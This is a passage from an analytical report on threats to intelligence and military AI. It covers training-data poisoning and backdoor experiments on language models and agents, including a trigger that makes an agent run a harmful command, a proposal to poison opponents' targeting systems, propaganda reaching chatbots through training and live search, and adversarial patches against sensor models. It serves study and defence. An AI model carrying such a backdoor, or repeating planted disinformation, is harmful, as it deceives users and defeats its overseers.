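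The second way, frontrunning poisoning, applies to Wikipedia and other sites the public can edit. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live page.

Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit records and the timing of past snapshots to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's documents "absent any other defensive measures". They expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure. Their estimates for other languages ranged from about 1 to 25 per cent, with a median of 8.2. These may matter more to an intelligence service than the English estimate, because models that work in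 less common languages tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

In their guidance *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain repeat the $60, $1,000 and 6.5 per cent figures from the 2023 work and call both techniques viable threats. They leave out the qualification about Wikipedia's defences. By then the figures were out of date in at least one respect, because six of the datasets had added cryptographic hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers. These hashes let a user check whether a picture has changed. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had none.

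### Planting a backdoor in a language model

In October 2025, researchers from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the success of a poisoning attack on a language model depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data. This seemed to protect large models, because even 0.1 per cent of their data is an impractical amount of text to plant.

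In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger models received more text, as is standard. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. A model with a working backdoor would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

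The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably in any of them with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or word fragments, which was 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

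This differs sharply from the threshold example, where extra honest data diluted the poison. One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the link between trigger and gibberish. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. They saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They saw it again when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of instructions and answers. There, the number of poisoned examples remained the most important factor even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

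The study has important limits. Gibberish is easy to plant and measure, and Anthropic says in its own account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviour or for models above 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining, the first stage of training, survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them included. Anthropic argues that this access was always the attacker's main difficulty, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

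In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would end up in a training set. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comments, 72 per cent of simulated insertions survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13 per cent, so getting 250 documents into the data would take nearly 200,000 attempts. That is within reach of automated accounts but far from trivial, and the estimate ignores any defences websites have against bots.

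Results conflict on whether the effects of poisoning persist through later training. Graf and colleagues used poison that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. Before instruction tuning, the poison made models of every size noticeably more likely to prefer the favoured company. After tuning, the shift at the highest dose was 7.4 percentage points in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 2.6 in the largest (1.3 billion).

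In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors meant to make a software agent run a harmful command, then put the models through a full course of clean later training. With the more effective of their two triggers, the attack still worked at least once in 32 tries on 13 per cent of test prompts in a model with 600 million parameters, and on 93 per cent in one with 4 billion. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on ordinary tests.

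The two groups' results may differ because they planted different things. Ordinary instruction data can move a general preference back towards neutral, while a rule tied to a trigger has no effect until the trigger appears. But this is only a plausible explanation, because the groups also used different models and different kinds of document. Hu and colleagues also do not show that 250 documents can plant a harmful command. In their main experiments, poison made up 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, roughly 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. With the smallest amount of poison, about 500,000 tokens, the trigger still worked on the largest model some of the time.

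*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines backdoors that an attacker plants during fine-tuning. Later training on clean human-preference data cut the backdoors' success rate almost to zero, "creating the appearance that the backdoor has been removed". Traces of a backdoor may still remain in a model after it stops working.

### A proposal to poison an opponent's systems

Some military writers see poisoning as a weapon to use as well as a threat. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, an Army lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly poison the reconnaissance and targeting systems of opponents such as China and Russia. The Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, published the article with a notice that it does not necessarily reflect official policy.

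The legal basis would be Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notification to Congress for covert action. Conti thinks such operations could begin in peacetime. An insider, such as a compromised engineer, would be the most effective route but also the riskiest. In Conti's view, poisoning takes far fewer resources to carry out than to defend against. It could make an opponent's drones misidentify American vehicles, and commanders who lost faith in their software might go back to slower human decisions.

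Conti raises several objections to poisoning an opponent's training data. The opponent could retaliate in kind, and the United States is particularly exposed because its military draws on open-source, commercial and foreign data. A corrupted system might harm civilians, and its owner could blame the United States. The practice could also weaken trust in AI everywhere. Its effect is uncertain, since poisoning only makes errors more likely, and an opponent might keep using a damaged system. Conti argues that protecting American troops justifies these risks, provided that lawyers and commanders control the operations tightly.

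That answer gives too little weight to the danger to civilians. In the threshold example, poison that raises the threshold makes the classifier miss hostile cases, but poison that lowers it makes the classifier call harmless things hostile. In a targeting system, the second error could kill people. Conti proposes triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, and Hu and colleagues showed that such precision is possible in a laboratory. Without the trigger, their models produced the harmful command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. They could measure this by running the finished models thousands of times, but a covert operator would seldom have the opponent's finished model to test.

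The argument about trust also contains a tension, because commanders will abandon their software only if they suspect something is wrong with it, and that suspicion would lead them to look for poisoned data.

### What has happened so far

No poisoning of an intelligence model has been publicly confirmed. Hershkovitz writes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but also that attacks on deployed language models "remain largely theoretical". None of the four real-world cases in the memorandum involves an intelligence system: Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users steered into bad behaviour in 2016; a research study on models that set doses of the drug warfarin; a Russian-linked network of propaganda sites; and work by Carlini and colleagues on Wikipedia and LAION, which changed neither.

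Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone else had used split-view poisoning. In the two datasets they checked, they found one domain whose new owner, a speculator, returned an advertisement in place of every image.

Deliberate poisoning occurs outside intelligence work. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of generative AI use against companies that collect web data. Some trap data-collecting software in endless generated pages, while others feed it plausible text and code full of mistakes. The study found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers draw on, and one page in FineWeb, a finished training dataset. A standard set of filters passed 93.6 per cent of the poisoned code, compared with 95 per cent of real code, although two-thirds of the poisoned samples contained errors.

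Comparing the figure of 564 with the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study is misleading, because those documents all linked the same trigger to the same response, while the activists' pages share no such pattern. Zhang and colleagues show that deliberately bad data gets into public collections, but not that it has changed any model's behaviour.

The lack of a confirmed intelligence case is weak evidence that none has occurred. An intelligence service that found a backdoor would have good reasons to keep it secret, and a working backdoor does not change ordinary test results. Some systems are more exposed than others. To poison a launcher detector trained on classified images, an attacker would probably need an insider, a compromised supplier or control over what the satellites photograph. A commercial language model that an agency adapts for its analysts has already been trained on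 the public web, where anyone can publish text.

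## Can disinformation published online reach analysts through AI systems?

False text on the public web can reach an intelligence analyst by three routes. A language model can learn it in training, an AI assistant can find it by live search and repeat it, or an agency's software can collect it directly as open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from published material). Researchers have often seen public chatbots with live search repeat false claims, though they disagree about how common this is. There is less evidence about the training route, and nobody has published a measurement of any of the three routes inside an intelligence service.

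### Training, live search and direct collection

Training is the slowest route because developers gather text months before they release a model. A false report published today can't change what a model already in use has learned. But a claim learned in training stays until developers retrain or replace the model, even if the original page has disappeared. Developers can't easily delete a single claim because no one part of the model stores it, so filtering the text before training works better.

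Live search can spread a false claim within hours. The software turns the user's question into a search query, fetches a handful of pages and passes their text to the model, which writes an answer from them. Once someone removes or blocks a false page, later answers no longer draw on it. The share of false text in the few pages the search returns matters more than the total amount on the web. Thousands of pages describe a famous battle, so one false account may never appear among the top ten results. A laboratory in a small Armenian town may be covered by only four pages, all from the same propagandist. Researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void.

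When an agency collects directly from websites, a false item enters its database the next time the agency is scheduled to visit the site. The item stays there with a date and a source, and an analyst may find it years later or developers may use it to retrain a model. To limit the damage, analysts have to grade sources and trace each report to its origin.

Copied reports are a particular problem for software that counts sources. Suppose a report of a troop movement is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 70 per cent of the time. If three sources confirm it independently, the probability that it is true rises to about 93 per cent. If two of them copied the first, the probability is still 70 per cent. Software that doesn't check where reports came from will treat both cases as strong confirmation.

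### The Pravda network

The most closely studied source of such copies is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish posts from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official sites in bulk. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, counted more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages for the Finnish research company CheckFirst. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

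Few people read the network's sites. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, audited the network's influence on chatbots in Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The full text, archived by the AI Incident Database, puts the average audience of one English-language site at 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably built to influence AI models, a tactic it named "LLM (large language model) grooming". *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, calls this purpose almost certain.

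High volume and low readership don't seem enough to support that conclusion. Automated translation costs very little, and an operator who has to impress a funder has a reason to publish millions of articles whether or not people or AI systems read them.

Evidence of intent is more direct for another organisation, the Social Design Agency in Moscow. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, a Bloomberg investigation (Baker and Bengani, 2026), examined 73 leaked files from the agency. The files include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks intended to shape how people understand politics and how chatbots describe it. One project for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). At least three sites for Armenia went online before the hosting company blocked them.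 The files show what the agency wanted to do, but not that it changed any model's answers.

DFRLab found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a web archive used to train language models, and reported signs that models had ingested them. Developers filter the archive before training, however, so an article in it may never reach a model. Propaganda, unlike a backdoor's trigger, also competes with honest accounts of the same events, so millions of articles may have less effect on a model than a few hundred documents written to plant a backdoor.

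As a precaution, the developers of the language model TildeOpen removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from their training text. In *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), they write that they know of no earlier model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way. Sadeghi and Blachez point out that blocking domains has limits because the network keeps adding new ones and the same claims remain available from the Russian outlets that first published them.

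### Why one audit found 33 per cent and another 5

Sadeghi and Blachez reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a similar test a few weeks later and found that they did so 5 per cent of the time (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, 2025).

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
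|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in 3 ways | 13 prompts, each put 8 times to each chatbot |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two studies' results are much closer on how often chatbots linked to Pravda sites than on how often they repeated false claims. This suggests that the chatbots in both tests came across the network's pages at fairly similar rates, and that most of the disagreement comes from how the researchers asked questions and scored answers.

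For each false claim, Sadeghi and Blachez wrote one neutral prompt, one that assumed the claim was true, and one meant to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. They did not report a separate rate for each type of prompt. The overall rate would still have been close to a third if the chatbots had complied with most of the prompts meant to produce misinformation and rejected nearly all the others.

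The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how often chatbots produce propaganda. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports on 504 responses from the free versions of four chatbots to prompts about seven false or manipulative narratives, in three languages. Neutral questions produced direct propaganda 7.2 per cent of the time, and questions with a false premise 4.2 per cent. When the prompt told the chatbot to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, the rate was 53.3 per cent. The average of the three rates, about 22 per cent, is far from each of them.

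Scoring also differed. Sadeghi and Blachez counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution", while Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. An answer such as "some reports say so, but this is unverified" could therefore count as misinformation under the first rule but not the second. Which rule is better depends on the user. A casual reader may take the warning seriously, but an analyst who records an invented event as "disputed" has already given it too much weight.

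Both samples are smaller than they look. Alyukov and colleagues put the same 13 prompts to each chatbot repeatedly, so if one more of them had fooled every chatbot, their 5 per cent result would have risen by more than seven percentage points. In a test of this size, the choice of a few claims can decide the result.

The studies also disagree about why chatbots cite Pravda sites. Alyukov and colleagues found 34 links to these sites. Twenty appeared in answers to prompts they had based on very specific Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories, and the other 14 in answers to NewsGuard's prompts. Questions about widely debunked claims produced no links. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite the network when nothing better is available, and that successful grooming would have produced links in answers to all kinds of questions.

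The pattern is good evidence that gaps in coverage matter, but weaker evidence of manipulation. A network that republishes everything will fill gaps without aiming at them, and it will have the most influence where nobody else has written. An adversary could also find or create a gap on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely here, because Pravda also copies so much material on well-covered subjects. The links a model cites also cannot show whether grooming works through training, since a model can repeat a claim it learned in training without citing any page.

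NewsGuard's audit shows that chatbots repeated claims the Pravda network had published, but not that the network caused them to. Of the 450 answers, about 151 repeated a false claim but only 56 linked to one of the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Some of these came from chatbots that never cite sources. Others may have drawn on the Russian outlets that Pravda copies, or accepted the question's premise.

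### Later tests with newer models

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe a much larger audit. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. Fewer than 10 per cent agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. They attribute the alarming earlier results mainly to a lack of scale, but a small sample makes a result noisy and could as easily have produced a rate that was too low. Some audits probably found high rates because of the questions they chose.

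For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that rates news sites, went to the other extreme and asked two models about topics that mainstream media had hardly covered. About 70 per cent of each model's 128 answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. "Contested" is a broader category than "false", but most of the gap between 70 and 10 per cent is probably because GDI chose only topics where it expected the models to repeat such claims.

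Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation. According to InternetUA, about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, and another 31 per cent used them without mentioning their source. Mistral's model, for example, confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power stations.

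Language may matter more for intelligence work than any of this. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6 per cent cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The assistants seldom identified those sources as state-affiliated.

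The Pravda network made up only 1 per cent of the hostile citations. Most went to Russian state media and institutions that do not hide who they are. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group in London, had already found a similar pattern in *Talking Points* (2025). Almost a fifth of the chatbot answers it studied about the war in Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but ISD notes that popular models rarely cite Pravda itself.

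The Latvian results also don't fit the data-void explanation very well, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Russian-language searches may rank large Russian outlets highly on any popular subject, and small propaganda sites highly only on obscure ones. That would reconcile the findings and make these two separate problems. The answers in the Latvian study were also generally factual, so the high rate of hostile citations doesn't imply a high rate of false answers.

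### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video posted online falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for videos of fake whistleblowers (Brandt, 2026, *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*). The group had spread a similar falsehood about Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota in the previous election campaign.

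The next morning, according to NewsGuard, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when asked about it. The sources that AI Overview cited did not mention the matter. Less than a day had passed, so the answers can't have come from training and almost certainly came from live search. The question was hard because someone had accused Talarico, so a correct answer had to add that the accusation was fabricated, and few reliable pages were available to show that.

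The chatbots' false answers were observed, but Storm-1516's role is an attribution by specialists. It is unknown whether the group meant to reach chatbots, and Brandt thinks it may have benefited by accident. The effect on voters is also unknown. Brandt argues that chatbots gave the claim more authority and a far wider audience than a social-media post could, but gives no count of the people who saw the answers. The video's views are on record.

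False claims can also reach AI systems through websites that imitate local newspapers. In July 2024, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated stories from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, in 32 per cent of answers. Some cited his fake local news sites as reliable sources. In January 2025, Dougan told a Moscow conference that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark clearly shows his intent, but as a propagandist speaking to Russian officials, he had good reason to exaggerate.

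### Fabricated images and war footage

False pictures can reach analysts through the same channels, and a vision model offers little protection. A detector trained to find aircraft will find them in a generated picture of an airfield if they look realistic, because it was not trained to distinguish real scenes from fake ones.

Investigators have usually exposed fakes by comparing them with material the forger didn't control. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's Defence Ministry published satellite images that it presented as evidence of Ukrainian missile launchers in the area. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with a commercial satellite image from the day of the crash. The vegetation and ground marks did not match, which meant the ministry had misdated its pictures. Bellingcat also argued that traces of editing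 software proved tampering, but image-forensics specialists criticised that method. The comparison with an independent image was stronger evidence, and an agency with its own satellites can easily make the same check.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, examined an image of an Israeli F-35 fighter supposedly shot down in the desert. The bystanders were as large as the vehicles near them, and the sand showed no sign of a crash. A video of another F-35 being hit, viewed more than 21 million times on TikTok, came from a flight-simulator game. Looking for errors of scale is a poor long-term defence because image generators keep improving, but tracing a clip to a game still works however realistic the picture is.

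A false claim can keep circulating after it has been debunked. In March 2026, videos made from genuine footage appeared to show two rock singers criticising Armenia's prime minister. Hovhannisyan and colleagues debunked the videos and, months later, asked four chatbots whether internationally known artists had criticised him. The chatbots confidently said yes in 11 of 24 answers. Some named artists who had not appeared in the videos, so the fakes may not fully explain the result. A model might also answer "yes" merely because artists often criticise politicians.

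### From public chatbots to intelligence services

Tests of public chatbots scored single answers from commercial products, so they do not measure harm inside intelligence services. An agency may use a different model, limit the sites it can search, and require an analyst to check each answer against intercepts or satellite images. No public study has counted how often a false claim got through such checks into a finished report or changed a decision. BISI's *Russia’s Pravda Network* warns that the network could compromise open-source intelligence, but does not measure whether it has.

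The risk to analysts could be lower or higher than the public figures suggest. Analysts often ask about obscure places and little-known officials, and many work in Russian. Public assistants relied most on Kremlin-aligned sources under such conditions. A test for intelligence use would need to take questions from real analytical work, plant falsehoods whose origin the testers know, and track each falsehood through to the final report.

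Interest in corrupting such data may grow as more armies depend on it. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy, with serious implications for civilian data users as well. They note that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems that support military decisions, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target American bases.

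Software can read millions of pages that no analyst would have opened, which gives an adversary a reason to write pages for it. Deceiving an enemy's intelligence service is an old practice, and the same false document could have misled a human reader. Civilians can be misled too, because they often use the same data. For instance, a navy that broadcasts false ship positions to confuse an opponent's software also misleads merchant ships nearby.

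*Private Eyes*, a 2023 report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, found that China's People's Liberation Army was using new technology to collect and analyse large amounts of public information for military intelligence. Private companies, state-owned firms and universities supplied data and platforms. The company's 2025 report, *Artificial Eyes*, concluded that the army had probably adapted foreign and Chinese language models for intelligence tasks. Procurement records and patent applications are good evidence of what an army wants, but they reveal little about how well the tools work or how carefully its analysts check the results.

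Such tools would also change the means and risks of Conti's proposal to poison Chinese and Russian systems. Conti considered an insider the most effective way in, but anyone who publishes on the public web can reach a system that reads it. To use that route, the United States would have to put falsehoods where its own citizens, allies and intelligence software could find them.

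## Do decoys, camouflage and adversarial patterns fool sensor models in the field?

Armies used camouflage and decoys against human observers long before classifiers existed. They can mislead a model that analyses camera or radar data by hiding a real object, so that the model misses it, or by presenting a false one, so that the model raises a false alarm. A plywood launcher, for example, can waste an analyst's time and perhaps a missile.

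Some tricks fool the sensor, while others exploit a weakness specific to the model. One way to tell them apart is to check whether a careful person would make the same mistake when looking at the same image.

| | Also fools a careful person | Fools only the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a real object | A launcher inside a shed | A printed pattern on a truck's roof |
| Presents a false object | An inflatable tank | A 3D-printed turtle that a model labels "rifle" |

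Retraining can correct the model's weakness with the truck, which is still visible in the image, but it can't help the model find the launcher in the shed, because the image contains no trace of it.

### How an attacker calculates a pattern

In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined how easily an opponent could hide a valuable object from American models that analyse photographs, radar images and intercepted speech. They concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies. The study is four years old, and its experiments used public datasets and RAND's own drone footage, not a military system.

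To design an attack, the opponent needs the target model or a home-made substitute. Software calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in the harmful direction. In the method RAND used,

altered image = original image + ε · sign(gradient of the error),

where ε is the size of the shift. The shifts are too small to notice one by one, but they add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight, typically about 0.01 in size, and adds the results. Shifting every number by 0.03, or 3 per cent of its range, can move the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.9, which is enough to change a close decision.

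RAND tested this on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten categories, such as trucks, ships and dogs. Its model classified 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing would have scored 10 per cent. Taking away all the attacker's knowledge restored only 10 of the 65 lost percentage points, and blurring the attacker's training pictures restored another two. The experiment hardly supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that "high knowledge requirements" are a main reason these attacks are hard to carry out. They suggest that CIFAR-10 may be so uniform that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the target. A launcher detector trained on classified images might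 be harder to imitate. The attacker in the experiment could also alter every pixel directly, which an army can't do to an opponent's camera without breaking into its network.

The researchers also tried a defence against model theft. The defender splits the training data, trains a separate model on each part, deploys one and keeps the rest as replacements. But each model learns from less data. Under an attack by someone who knew neither the design nor the data, a model trained on all the data kept its 18 per cent accuracy, while three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored only 10 to 12 per cent. The defence therefore makes sense only if theft is likely. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way weakened the attacks much more, but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent.

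### Printed patches seen from the air

An adversarial patch is a computed pattern that an attacker prints and places on or near an object. RAND researchers attached patches to a Jeep, drove it through desert and dense foliage, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detectors they tested. When they added the patches to images by computer, detection fell almost to zero. Outdoors, the patches interfered with detection at low altitude, in one case making a detector treat the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly 100 feet, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

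One detector often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. Like the Air Force target recogniser, it failed in unfamiliar conditions without anyone trying to deceive it.

The size of patch needed to defeat a high-flying aircraft depends more on how many of the camera's pixels cover the patch than on altitude. Zhang and colleagues infer that an opponent would need patches at least the size of football fields. With the same lens, a one-metre pattern that works at 100 feet would have to be 250 metres wide at 25,000 feet, but surveillance aircraft carry much longer lenses. A camera sharp enough to tell a Jeep from a lorry will also resolve some of a pattern that covers the Jeep's roof. The pattern would have to be coarse, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to design it, but it wouldn't need to be as large as a football field.

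A later field test found effects above RAND's limit. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, laid them on car roofs and filmed the cars from the tenth floor, about 40 metres (130 feet) up. The detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of its usual level. From a drone at 60 metres (about 200 feet), it fell to 21 per cent in shade but only to 51 and 75 per cent in two tests in sunlight.

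These results weaken the 100-foot figure but support RAND's broader point that laboratory success carries over poorly to the field. In computer tests, strips laid around the car lowered the detector's confidence more than a patch on its roof did, but outdoors the roof patch worked better. Woo and Lee gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3, and their outdoor tests measured its confidence rather than the share of cars it missed.

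Their computer tests compared a calculated roof patch with a random one of the same size. Mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 for both locating and naming objects, was 56 on clean images. The calculated patch cut it to 6 and the random one cut it to 20, so most of the loss required no knowledge of the model. The outdoor measurements compare patched cars with bare ones, so some of the effect there may also come simply from covering the roof.

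### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND's researchers argue that even a very good patch would not hide a moving vehicle from video. If the patch works in 99 per cent of frames, and the camera records 30 frames a second, the model still detects the vehicle on average once every 3.3 seconds. They think a well-designed program could build an accurate track from these detections.

In an endnote, Zhang and colleagues state that the figure assumes uncorrelated errors, which treats each frame as an independent test. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same vehicle from the same angle in the same light, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If conditions changed only every ten seconds, and the patch either worked or failed for the whole of each period, the model would still detect the vehicle in 1 per cent of frames, but the patch would fail on average only once every 17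 minutes or so. The chance of detecting the vehicle at least once in a given minute would fall from almost 100 per cent to about 6 per cent.

The ten-second figure is invented, and real footage falls somewhere between the two cases. Correlation between frames also helps the observer, because a patch that fails for ten seconds gives them 300 consecutive frames in which to detect the vehicle. But the 3.3-second figure can't show that patches are useless on moving vehicles. A better test would measure how long a vehicle stays hidden.

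*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a small civilian test of this kind. The researchers filmed a pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 kilometres an hour. The detector found the pedestrian with over 90 per cent confidence when a sheet of paper on their chest was blank, but failed completely when the sheet carried the researchers' pattern. This patch kept the pedestrian undetected for longer than rival designs. A person a short distance in front of a phone camera is a much easier case than a lorry seen from an aircraft.

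### Radar reflectors and altered voices

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar pulses, so it works at night and through vegetation. Paint makes little difference to it, but a corner reflector, a cheap piece of metal with three faces, shows up as a bright spot. Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors one foot wide and added them to radar images of ten types of military vehicle. A reflector at the centre of each vehicle cut the detector's mean average precision (mAP) from 57 to 32 per cent, while reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. After retraining on images with centred reflectors, the detector scored 56 per cent.

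The researchers concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide, partly because a bright spot attracts attention. The retraining result is encouraging but narrow, because it depends on the defender already knowing about the reflectors and the opponent continuing to put one in the middle of each vehicle. They did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could hide everything nearby.

An opponent with a suitable transmitter could instead send false radar signals that insert or conceal objects anywhere in the image. This would require tracking the radar very accurately, but it would fool people as well as software. An opponent able to do this has little reason to use noise that fools only the model.

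For signals intelligence, RAND tested a model that identifies speakers in Mandarin recordings. It named the right speaker 82 per cent of the time. The researchers compared a sophisticated attack, which adds calculated noise too faint to hear, with three crude changes to the recording.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated noise | 70% |
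| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison was uneven, though the crude methods appear to win it easily. The calculated noise was designed to fool software that transcribes speech, but RAND used it on software that identifies speakers. It was very effective against transcription. The researchers made a system transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", with no audible difference in the recording. The noise failed when they played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. In another radio test, even unaltered recordings arrived with too much static for the transcription software to work properly.

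Zhang and colleagues are less reassuring about speech than about images. They cite a newer attack, FAKEBOB, that only needs to query the model and succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of tests when played through the air. Those tests took place in quiet rooms with the speaker next to the microphone, but the researchers thought such attacks could be approaching practical use.

Cutting the sampling rate by just 10 per cent, which a human listener would not notice, significantly reduced the model's accuracy. An opponent can therefore exploit this weakness without calculating anything, and might trigger it by accident with a cheap radio. RAND suggests training on many sampling rates, or converting every recording to the lowest one before analysis.

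### Combining several sensors

A pattern printed for a camera has no effect on a radar or a radio receiver, so RAND recommends combining several kinds of sensor. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. If three sensors each miss 10 per cent of launchers independently, the vote misses only 2.8 per cent, because at least two sensors must miss the same launcher. If all three miss the same launchers, perhaps because those are in tunnels, the vote still misses 10 per cent.

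Zhang and colleagues use a fatal accident to show how a system with several sensors can fail. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among the three would also have failed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and federal investigators reported that this would have prevented the crash.

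Nobody was trying to deceive the car, so the accident shows only that sensors can fail together. As a remedy, RAND proposes keeping a running record of each object, matching new detections to it and combining the evidence over time.

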